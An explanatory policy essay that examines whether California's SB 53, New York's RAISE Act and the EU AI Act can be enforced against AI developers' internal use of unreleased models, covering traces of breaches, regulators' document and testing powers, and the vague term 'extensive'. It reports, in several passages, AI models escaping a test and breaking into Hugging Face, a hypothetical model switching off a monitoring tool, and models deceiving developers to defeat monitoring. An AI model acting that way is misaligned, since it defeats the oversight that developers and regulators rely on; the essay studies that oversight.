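# Can rules on AI developers' internal use of their own models be enforced?

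## What the rules on internal AI use require, and what enforcing them involves

Internal use, which researchers also call internal deployment, is a company's use of an AI model it developed, without access for outsiders. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, often use those models internally before any customer gets them. Most AI rules start to apply when a product reaches the market. Two US state laws signed in late 2025 also impose duties on developers' internal use, which customers and outside researchers can't see. Whether anyone can enforce these duties depends on what traces a breach leaves, who may demand documents, what counts as proof, and how much a penalty would hurt the developer.

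### What internal use looks like

Programming is the clearest example of internal use. A developer gives its engineers a model that can read and change the company's private code, and the model writes much of the new code, including code for training its successor. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated that AI wrote about 90% of internal code in 2025. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026), a comparison of American and European rules, cites this figure.

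A model can also do research. With the right permissions, it can read the results of one experiment, design the next and start the training run on the company's computers. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, set targets of September 2026 for an automated research intern and March 2028 for a full automated researcher.

Some internal models also lack safeguards that the released models have. Developers train the public version of a model to refuse dangerous requests, but their own researchers often work with a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request.

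Internal use differs from release to customers in ways that matter to a regulator. A customer reaches the model through a metered interface with limited permissions, while an employee may be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, connect it to other systems or let it change production software. A release also happens on a specific date, whereas an internal model can go from experiment to daily tool over weeks, with retraining along the way, without anyone announcing that its use has begun. Once a product is out, users complain about it, academics test it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper stress that internal use produces none of these signals unless the company chooses to disclose something.

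The gap may widen. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, written for the safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected the most advanced systems to appear first inside the companies that build them. They thought some might never be released, because a company that uses a system to do its researchers' work may gain more by keeping it to itself.

### The duties in California and New York

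California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. New York's is the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. On 27 March 2026, she signed an amendment that brought it closer to California's law (law firm Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

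In both states the duties on internal use fall on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. They must publish a report when they deploy a new model. Both statutes define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model kept within the company doesn't require a report.

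The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires the developer to write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, a document describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps to make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The framework must cover such risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally". The developer must periodically send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from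 internal use.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats these duties almost word for word. It differs mostly in its provisions for administering and enforcing them.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic |
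| Who receives the internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| How often | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies | Every three months, or on another schedule that the office agrees to |
| Register of developers | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years; public list |
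| Who can sue over a breach of the framework | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Effective date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

WSGR Data Advisor's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025) gives January 2026 as the effective date for most of SB 53. New York's effective date was unchanged when Public.Law checked the code for *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* (2026) on 10 November 2026, so as of early December the RAISE Act does not yet bind anyone. Illinois followed both states in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law on the same model, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

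Neither California nor New York sets a standard for what counts as a good risk review. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) explains that each company sets the standard in its own framework, and the law then holds the company to it. Two developers can therefore have quite different obligations under the same statute, and a developer that commits to little in its framework has few obligations it could break. New York's demand for detail puts some pressure on developers to write fuller frameworks, though how much will depend on what the new office accepts.

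*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this design. Companies hold most of the technical knowledge, so the law trusts them to devise their own safeguards while government bodies verify their claims. For internal use, that verification is weak. According to the committee's analysis, legislators responded to the bill's opponents by dropping a requirement for independent audits and removing assessments of internal models from public disclosure. The remaining requirement is a confidential summary, which is exempt from public-records requests and does not include the underlying test results.

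As Kwon and Casper read the rules, under the Code of Practice that accompanies the EU AI Act, signatories are expected to assess and reduce systemic risks over a model's entire life, including development before release, and to report serious incidents even from models they never release. They have to submit a detailed report on each model only when they place it on the market. The argument that the Act covers purely internal models depends on an untested reading of its definitions and recitals.

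### Enforcement as a chain of six links

Kwon and Casper describe the normal order of oversight: an authority establishes that an activity falls under its rules, compels disclosure, assesses compliance and enforces. For internal use, they argue, the order turns circular, since the authority needs information to establish its jurisdiction and needs jurisdiction to get the information. Dividing the sequence a little more finely makes it easier to see where a given rule would fail:

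1. The authority knows whom the rule binds.
2. A breach leaves a trace.
3. The authority can compel the evidence.
4. The evidence proves the breach.
5. A sanction follows.
6. The sanction outweighs what the company gained.

The chances of getting past the first five links multiply, so the overall chance can be low even when each one is fairly high. If, for illustration, each link holds 80% of the time once the earlier ones have held, a breach ends in a sanction about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A company that considered only the money would then compare its gain from the breach with a third of the fine.

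Suppose a large developer promises in its framework that a safety committee will assess the risks of any new model before more than 200 employees use it. In March a rival announces something impressive. The head of research gives all 3,000 engineers access to the newest model and lets the model start training runs, and the committee never meets.

The law clearly binds a company of this size, although California keeps no register that would confirm it. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) will require a large developer to have a current statement on file before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The resulting list will name companies but not the models they run internally. The framework duties do not apply to a firm that, together with its affiliates, takes in less than $500 million, even if its model is very capable and its staff use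 it widely.

The skipped review leaves plenty of evidence inside the company, including a change in access permissions, usage logs and a gap in the committee's minutes, but perhaps none outside it. The quarterly summary need not reveal the breach, because both statutes require a summary of "any assessment", and here nobody made one. To an official, a summary that omits the model would look the same as one from a quarter in which the model did not exist.

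SB 53 protects some safety staff who tip off the state. To demand evidence after a tip, California's Attorney General would have to use general powers outside the Act, such as an investigative subpoena, which orders someone to hand over documents or testify before any lawsuit is filed. The Act has the Office of Emergency Services receive summaries but gives it no express power to demand the material behind them. New York's office can at least write rules that add reporting requirements. Developers also may not have kept the relevant records. SB 53 requires them to keep for five years whatever they redact from published documents, but it has no similar rule for access logs or committee minutes.

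Proof is easy in this case if the logs survive, because the framework includes a specific number. If the company had promised only a review before "extensive" use, the statute's word, its lawyers could argue that the rollout was a pilot and so not extensive. Neither Act defines the word. Kwon and Casper say it might refer to the length or volume of use, the degree of integration with other systems, or how far the company relies on the output.

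A sanction requires a lawsuit, which the officials who read the summaries cannot bring. In New York, the office must consider passing summaries on to the Attorney General. The matching clause in SB 53 covers incident reports and employees' reports but not the internal-use summaries, so it is unclear how a suspicious summary would reach the Attorney General.

If the state wins, the company pays at most $1 million for a first violation, which it can weigh against whatever it gained by giving 3,000 engineers a better model some weeks early.

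Even before money is considered, the weakest point in enforcement is the evidence a violation leaves behind. The state has no reason to investigate unless an informant comes forward, though with an informant and a precise framework it has a reasonable case.

### Unenforceable, unenforced and vague rules

A rule is unenforceable when at least one link cannot hold with the powers and records that exist, so the authority could not build an effective case however hard it tried. A rule is unenforced when every link could hold but the authority does not act because it lacks staff, money or will, as with a speed limit on a road that the police never patrol. A rule is vague when its words do not settle what counts as a breach, so the two sides would still disagree even with a complete record of what the company did.

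Critics of internal-use rules can easily confuse unenforced rules with unenforceable ones, and the remedies have little in common. An unenforced rule needs a budget or a more determined Attorney General, while an unenforceable one needs new powers or new records. Whether a rule is unenforceable therefore depends on the powers and records available, and can change. In California, the duty to carry out the skipped review is close to unenforceable if nobody reports the omission. It would be much easier to enforce if developers had to notify the state whenever a new model passed a set number of internal users, with logs to support the figure.

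The word "extensively" is vague, but clearer drafting can fix that. New York's office could define the word using its power to adopt rules for carrying out the state's Act. SB 53 provides no similar way to define it. The Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not to the meaning of "extensively". A court or the legislature could settle the meaning. A developer could also settle it for itself by putting a number in its framework, though a company that prefers room to argue has little reason to do so.

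Some complaints about enforcement concern cases that no rule covered. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California's AI safety law, SB 53, did not cover the episode, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires developers to report only a narrow set of "critical safety incidents". Most of the categories require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The remaining one, a model deceiving its own developer to defeat monitoring, excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Better detection would not have helped, because the break-in was already public. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after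 the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*).

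## Which breaches leave traces that outsiders can see

An observable breach is a violation that leaves a trace outsiders can see without help from anyone inside the company. Outsiders include journalists, customers, victims, rival firms and the agency that receives the developer's filings. A breach that only employees could report is not observable in this sense.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the law's enacted text, attaches penalties to four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance, not reporting a critical safety incident, and not complying with one's own framework. New York's list is the same. For someone trying to detect a breach, the four failures come down to three kinds:

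- A missing filing. The developer never publishes or sends something it owes, such as a framework, an internal-use summary or an incident report.
- A false or incomplete filing. The document arrives, but it misstates or leaves out something that matters.
- Conduct that departs from the framework. The developer skips a step it promised or does something it ruled out, whatever its paperwork contains.

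Whoever is expecting a filing can notice if it is missing. An official can spot a false filing only by comparing it with the facts, and spotting a departure from the framework requires knowing what happened inside the company. Public filings are the easiest to check. Anthropic has published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, and anyone could notice if it disappeared from the company's website. But the one regular filing devoted to internal use, the quarterly summary, is confidential.

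### Seven cases

| Case | Kind of breach | Trace | Who holds it | Can an outsider see it unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A summary never sent | Missing filing | Nothing arrives by the due date | The state agency | The agency can; the public can't |
| A summary that omits a finding | Incomplete filing | Test results that don't match the summary | The company | No |
| Monitoring promised but not run | Conduct | A gap in alerts and logs | The company | No |
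| Wide internal use before review | Conduct | Access permissions, usage logs, no review on file | The company | No |
| A reportable incident not reported | Missing filing | Internal incident records; injuries, if any | The company, sometimes victims | Only if the harm reaches outsiders |
| Stolen model weights | Often none; possibly conduct | Network logs; later, copies in circulation | The company and the thief | Only if a copy surfaces |
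| A model that damages an outside system | Often none; possibly conduct or a missing report | The victim's own logs | The victim | Yes, though the cause may be unclear |

Because SB 53 lets developers choose their own schedules for sending summaries, California's Office of Emergency Services can tell that one is late only by keeping track of each company's latest letter about its schedule. The public can't check, because the annual report that the Office must produce from January 2027 covers critical safety incidents and doesn't have to list which developers sent their summaries.

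An omitted finding is much harder to detect. Suppose a company's testers find that a model switched off a monitoring tool in 3 of 200 trials, and the summary reports "no significant evasion of oversight". The official reading the summary has nothing to compare it with. That might change if the company later releases the model. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, for example, commits Meta to including evidence from earlier internal deployments in the reports it publishes at release. An official who had kept the summary could compare it with such a report, but the company writes both.

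The official would also have to show that the omission made the summary materially misleading. SB 53 excuses statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. New York's original Act expressly covered misleading "omissions", according to the National Law Review, but the amended text mentions only statements.

If a developer skips monitoring or rolls out a model internally too early, all the evidence stays inside the company. How much that evidence would prove depends on the wording of the developer's framework. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the frameworks of five leading developers "sometimes lack quantitative thresholds" and clear decision authority. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for release, a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test that compares what a model answers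 when asked neutrally with what it answers under pressure to lie. An outside researcher with access to xAI's model Grok could run MASK to check whether the released version meets that threshold. The framework has one sentence on reviews before internal use, in which xAI undertakes to review "catastrophic risks like oversight evasion before extensive rollout". Outsiders cannot test a model while only employees have access to it.

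An outsider who learned of a broken promise would still need to know whether the law covered it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is separate from its older Preparedness Framework, which describes the company's own approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. A departure from the older document may therefore break no law. A published framework can also be out of date, because a developer has 30 days to publish a material change.

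California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident, and the New York State Senate text gives them 72 hours from when they have enough facts to reasonably believe one occurred. Only the company is likely to know when either period began. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators narrowed some categories of incident to those that cause harm. Such incidents will often have victims, and so produce hospital records, police reports or news coverage. A model that deceives its own developer is the exception, because only people who work for the company are likely to notice.

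Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Both states require developers to report the theft of weights only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's original Act listed theft without that condition. If a foreign intelligence service stole a developer's best unreleased model, the developer might therefore be able to tell nobody without breaking a reporting duty. The theft could suggest that the developer had neglected the security practices in its framework, but good security sometimes fails too, and the thieves would have every reason to keep the theft secret.

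Damage to someone else's system is the most visible of the seven, as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face showed, because the victim has its own logs and doesn't need the developer's cooperation. The victim may not be able to tell from those logs whether an employee, a customer or the model itself began the attack, and it won't be able to tell whether the developer had done its risk review. Neither state's Act prohibits the damage as such, so causing it may not be a breach.

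Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. It expects the state to act only in fairly egregious cases. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* gives a more hopeful account, describing the framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports as a "continuous feedback loop". The seven cases mostly support the first view. Regular filings let an official ask why a risk mentioned in a spring filing is missing from the summer one, but the company writes both filings.

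### Kwon and Casper's three gaps

Kwon and Casper explain why outsiders see so little evidence. In January 2026 they compared the EU AI Act and its Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. They found that all four had the same three gaps in different forms.

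The first is unclear scope. A rule may exempt research, define deployment as release to outsiders, or let companies set their own thresholds. The federal bill would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. It would ban developers that don't comply from deploying models, but the ban applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so it could not prevent purely internal use. The EU Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think a model that speeds up commercial AI development falls outside that exemption. The two state laws name internal use, and their main ambiguity is the word "extensively".

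The second gap comes from assessing a continuously changing system on fixed dates. Customers want a product to stay stable between versions, but internal models face no similar pressure. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then spends February retraining it daily, connecting it to new tools and changing how staff work with it. By March the system may be far more capable, even though no single change met the company's own criteria for a new disclosure. An assessed model can also split into several variants that develop separately. A quarterly summary follows, but Kwon and Casper warn that such reports may be little more than "periodic snapshots of moving targets".

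European signatories must reassess when, for example, a model's tools or computing power change. That avoids the calendar problem, but the company still judges whether the change has "materially undermined" its earlier safety case. Gradual change makes a breach harder to detect because an investigator needs a date by which the company should have acted. If a model went from experiment to everyday tool in 50 small steps, the company can argue that no single step required a review.

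The third gap is that only the company knows which internal systems exist, what they can do and how staff use them. An authority therefore needs jurisdiction to get the facts that would establish its jurisdiction, such as the computing power used in training. The federal bill would give the Department of Energy strong powers to request material, but only from companies it already knew to ask. Kwon and Casper think a company could break that duty for years without being detected, unless an employee spoke up or the company released the model.

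The circularity is less serious for today's best-known developers. xAI declares in its framework that it complies with SB 53, which nearly concedes that the law applies to it. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have published frameworks too, and revenue above $500 million is hard to hide. The authority therefore knows to watch these firms but lacks evidence about what they are doing.

The argument is stronger for a company that nobody thinks of as an AI developer. Suppose a trading firm with $2 billion in revenue trains a very large model for its own use and sells no AI products. SB 53 would bind it, but without a register, California might never notice that its framework was missing, because the firm would look like thousands of others that the law doesn't cover. Legislators anticipated part of this problem. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider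 whether people other than the developer can verify who is covered, but the law doesn't tell it to consider whether they can verify what a covered company does.

### Borderline cases of "extensive" use

Kwon and Casper slightly overstate the role of "extensive" use by treating it as the threshold that triggers obligations. The word appears in only one of the ten topics a framework must cover, the review before a model's release or wide use. The other duties on internal use, including the summaries, don't depend on it. The vagueness of "extensive" therefore mainly affects when a company must carry out that review.

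For that question it matters a great deal. Consider four uses of an unreleased model:

- Thirty researchers work with it all day for six months, and it can start training runs on its own.
- Three thousand employees use it in a chat window to draft emails. It has no access to code or tools.
- One engineer runs 10,000 copies over a weekend to search for a better training method.
- It reads every post on a social network to decide what each user sees.

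The last is close to a real plan. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk's announcement that Grok would read every post and watch every video on X, more than 100 million a day. Users would see the results but would not have access to the model in that role, so this could count as internal use.

If "extensively" refers to the number of employees using the model, only the email case clearly qualifies. If it refers to the amount of computing, the weekend search and the social network qualify. If it refers to how far the company relies on the model for important work, the thirty researchers' use is the strongest case, and the emails hardly count. All three readings are reasonable, but some cases are clear on any of them. If all of a company's engineers have spent months using a model that can change the company's production software, the company is using that model extensively, and a judge would probably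 agree.

A framework can avoid the problem by naming the events that require testing. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, written by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Under it, the developer runs at least a light round of tests before giving new teams access, before giving the model new tools and before using it "to run significant internal operations", among other points. A company's records can show when the first two happened. Those two would cover the email rollout and the researchers' model, provided the emails reached new teams and the power to start training runs counted as a new tool. Whether the third covers the weekend search might depend on what "significant" means, which is again vague.

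Kwon and Casper describe the same trade-off for legislators. A test based on function, such as whether the company relies on the model for consequential work, matches the risk well but depends on what the company reports about itself. A mechanical limit, such as a cap on the total computing power used to run a model, is easier to verify but may match the risk poorly. Of the four cases, a computing limit would probably catch the weekend search and the social network, but it could miss the thirty researchers, whose model is the one helping to build its successor.

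### Indirect signs and why suspicion is not proof

Executives sometimes talk about internal deployment in public. Dario Amodei, for instance, told Axios that Anthropic's model Claude was playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Kwon and Casper use such statements as evidence, although they also write that internal deployment generates no external signals.

Staff statements are probably the most informative of the indirect signs. xAI says it may publish figures including the share of its code written by its models. If a company's figure rose from 20% to 70% in one quarter, an outsider could reasonably conclude that internal use had spread. A paper reporting experiments on an unreleased model shows that the model exists and that at least some employees have used it.

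Outsiders can infer from a product release that a company was using the model internally beforehand. A model that reaches customers in September existed in August, and staff were probably using it then. This evidence comes late, and it will become less useful if companies release fewer of their models, as Stix and colleagues expect.

Hiring and electricity use are weaker evidence. An advertisement for engineers to manage "fleets of internal agents" suggests that a company plans to use them. A fast-growing company that stops recruiting programmers may be using models to do the work, or it may be short of money. Electricity use can indicate that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a new model, answering customers' questions or running internal agents. Computing records could distinguish these uses, but the company or its cloud provider holds them.

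To prove that a company broke its promise to review a model before wide use, the Attorney General would have to show that staff used that particular model, that their use was extensive in the framework's sense, and that the company had not done the review. The signs visible to outsiders are mainly evidence on the first two points. When Amodei said that AI wrote about 90% of Anthropic's code, the code could have come from a model that customers already had, or from an unreleased one that had passed every review.

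Some invented figures show how little such a sign should change an official's mind. Suppose one company in ten skips its review, and 80% of the companies that skip it boast about how much code their models write, as do 60% of those that comply. After hearing a boast, the official should raise the chance of a skipped review from 10% to about 13%, or 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.54), which is well below the usual civil standard of more likely than not. Adding more signs of the same sort doesn't help much, because hiring, electricity use and staff statements are all evidence of heavy use. Together they could make heavy use almost certain and still provide little evidence of whether the company skipped its review.

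Public suspicion can still prompt a company to make a public statement about its compliance with the framework, such as when a spokesperson tells a reporter that the company reviewed the model first. If the statement is materially false, it may be a separate violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The proof that it is false, however, remains inside the company.

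The most useful sign would be one that a compliant company would almost never produce. For example, an engineer might write online that her team had been using the new model for a month before the safety committee met. If engineers at only 1% of compliant companies wrote such a post, compared with 20% of companies that skipped the review, the same calculation would raise the official's estimate from 10% to about 69%. Even then, the official would need the access logs and the committee's minutes to rule out a mistake about the dates.

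## Powers to demand information and to inspect

An official who suspects that a developer skipped a risk review needs to see access logs and committee minutes, which the company holds. Four kinds of legal power could help, from least to most intrusive: receiving the company's reports, demanding particular documents, testing a model, and placing inspectors on the premises, for a day or permanently. The table applies each power to the company that gave 3,000 engineers its newest model before its safety committee had met.

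| Power | What it would show about the skipped review | Who holds it over a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Receive reports | Probably nothing, because the company writes them | European Commission; California's Office of Emergency Services; New York's new office from January 2027 |
| Demand documents | Permissions, usage logs and minutes, if the official asks for the right ones | European Commission; the Attorneys General of California and New York |
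| Test a model | How dangerous the model is, but not whether the committee met | European Commission |
| Enter premises or place staff there | The rollout as it happens, or records the company left out of its answers | Nobody, under the EU's rules on general-purpose models or the AI laws of California and New York |

The less intrusive power is sometimes the more useful one. Minutes and logs would be better evidence of a skipped review than any test of the model. Testing helps more when a developer files something false, such as a summary in which it claims that a model cannot evade monitoring when an evaluator can watch the model do so.

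### What the European Commission can demand

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission alone enforces its rules on general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). Providers of the most capable of these, called models "with systemic risk", must also assess and reduce the risks the models pose. The AI Office, part of the Commission, carries out this enforcement. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes them as three steps of increasing severity.

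The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires and for "any additional information" it needs to assess compliance. That wording is broad enough to include minutes and access logs. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. The provider can reply through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

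The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model on two grounds. The first is to judge compliance, if the information it obtained under Article 91 is not enough. The second is to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, and in that case the office does not have to request information first.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to get as much access as the developer's own employees have. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The access may include the source code, the model weights, the hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off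 logging of the evaluators' activity, so that the developer can't work out what they were looking for.

Each decision sets its own deadline for granting access, since the regulation has no standard one, and a company can ask for more time if it gives reasons. The Commission may appoint outside experts, but it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or its competitors over at least the previous 12 months. This could constrain its choice, because the people who know how to test frontier models have often done so for the companies that build them. Christoph says there are few qualified independent evaluators.

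Under Article 93 of the *EU AI Act*, the Commission may then request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

Before the Commission can fine a company, it must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The March 2026 draft allowed only 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The company can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with other firms' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole unredacted file, except the Commission's internal papers, if they agree not to share it with their client.

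These steps take time, and an internal model may change daily in the meantime. In urgent cases the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the provider has broken the law. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine, and each formal step restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. The long period is useful for internal breaches because they may come to light only when an employee leaves or a model is released.

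Neither Articles 91 to 93 nor the implementing regulation allows officials to enter a company's offices. The Commission has that power over very large online platforms, under the Digital Services Act, and over companies it suspects of running cartels. Without this power over AI developers, officials depend on the developer to search its own files. The developer risks a fine if it leaves something out, but the Commission would first have to learn that the missing document existed. Access to the hosting infrastructure is only a partial substitute, because the regulation grants it for evaluating a model, which probably doesn't include searching for committee minutes.

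### The first requests, August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mätzler notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can be penalised for answering a simple request falsely, but not for declining to answer. Article 91 has no such optional version, and providers "shall supply" what the Commission asks for.

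More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). The Commission confirmed the number on 1 September but did not name the companies. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, describes the requests as a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

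The Commission's spokesman said the questions were mostly about safety and copyright. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission asked how providers protect their models from security threats, whether they allow independent outside testing, and how they monitor models after release. Mätzler says providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their additional duties. None of the reported topics is specifically about internal use, and monitoring after release concerns only models that customers already have. The answers could still be useful, because a developer that describes its security against theft will probably also have to describe how it protects unreleased weights.

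The European Commission says in its published answers on enforcement that its first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, and that it keeps its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Christoph expects companies that have not signed the Code of Practice, such as Meta, to receive more requests and more detailed ones. He also thinks the AI Office is understaffed, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

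An incident from May 2026 shows the limits of relying on what companies report. OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages. According to Soares, the Commission later acknowledged that OpenAI had not submitted the report the AI Act required.

### Whether the powers reach a model that never goes on sale

Articles 91 to 93 apply to providers of general-purpose models. If a model that never leaves the company falls outside the Act's definitions, the Commission may have no right to test it.

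Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an essay by Zhang Ying on unreleased models in law, sets out the case against the Commission, which rests on three definitions in the Act. The definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time, for distribution or use. On this reading, the duties to document a model, test it and report serious incidents begin only at release. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was for internal research, and the company never intended to release it. Zhang concludes that there is substantial room to argue about whether such a model is exempt.

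Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, starts from the same incident but takes the opposite side, arguing that models a company never releases may still fall under the Act. OpenAI's technical report attributed the "broadest confirmed role" in the break-in to an internal-only research model.

The fullest argument for including internal models comes from Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarises a longer memorandum, Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*. It relies on the Act's distinction between a model and an AI system, the working product built around a model. The Act covers systems that a company "puts into service", which can include putting them into service for its own use. Apollo Research finds four routes by which an internal system could be covered:

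- The developer makes the system available for its own use in the EU.
- The developer makes it available on the EU market in a business context, which could include its own business.
- The developer is based in the EU, or its staff there use the system.
- The system runs abroad, but people in the EU use its output.

All four routes apply to systems, but the Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93 apply to models. Apollo Research connects the two through Recital 97, one of the Act's introductory explanatory paragraphs. Under that recital, a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts the system into service. Frontier developers usually do this, because engineers can't do much with a model that isn't connected to tools, files and permissions.

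Recital 97 is the weak point because recitals help courts interpret a law but don't create duties on their own. It also exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The Commission's guidelines take the same approach. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, internal use counts as placing a model on the market when it is essential to something the company supplies to others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU.

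Weil's *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* gives the example of a financial company whose model recommends investments. Only staff use the model, but the Act applies because the company's services to clients depend on it. In the second example, a company's model helps employees draft internal reports and summarise their work, so the Act does not apply.

A frontier developer's coding model is harder to classify. If it writes most of the code for a chatbot that Europeans pay for, the Commission could call it essential to that product. The developer could reply that its engineers would otherwise write the code themselves, only more slowly, and that a model that only saves time is not essential. This argument weakens as the company comes to depend on the model. The case for calling a model essential is weaker if it only runs experiments for a possible future product.

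Two research exemptions complicate this further. One covers models developed and used solely for scientific research, which Apollo Research interprets as excluding work aimed at a product. The other covers research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or goes into service. Apollo Research thinks this exemption ends when the model is first deployed, even internally. It might still exempt a model that has only ever run in tests, and the models that broke into Hugging Face were being tested at the time.

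The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The notification duty supports this, since companies must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, which happens well before release. But both points would also hold if the duties covered only models that the company means to sell, starting during their development. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on models still in testing, because legislators built the Act around products entering a market. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) likewise concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

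The argument for coverage seems to me stronger for a model that a developer's engineers rely on every day than for a research prototype, but no court has ruled on either. This uncertainty matters least for the power to demand documents, because every well-known developer already has a model on the European market and is therefore a provider. The Commission can ask a provider for anything it needs to judge compliance, which might include records of an internal model that helped to build or monitor the released one.

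It matters more for testing, since a developer could refuse access to an unreleased model and leave the EU's courts to decide whether the Act covers it. Of the corrective measures, withdrawing or recalling a model achieves nothing if the model was never on the market, but an order to reduce the risk could still work. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators might restrict a model's internet access until its developer has fixed the problem.

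### What California and New York can demand before anyone is harmed

In California, the Office of Emergency Services receives the internal-use summaries, but the power to demand more information belongs to another body. SB 53 gives the office no express power to demand the test results behind the summaries, test a model or visit a developer. If a summary looks thin, an official can write to the company for more detail, but the company may not answer.

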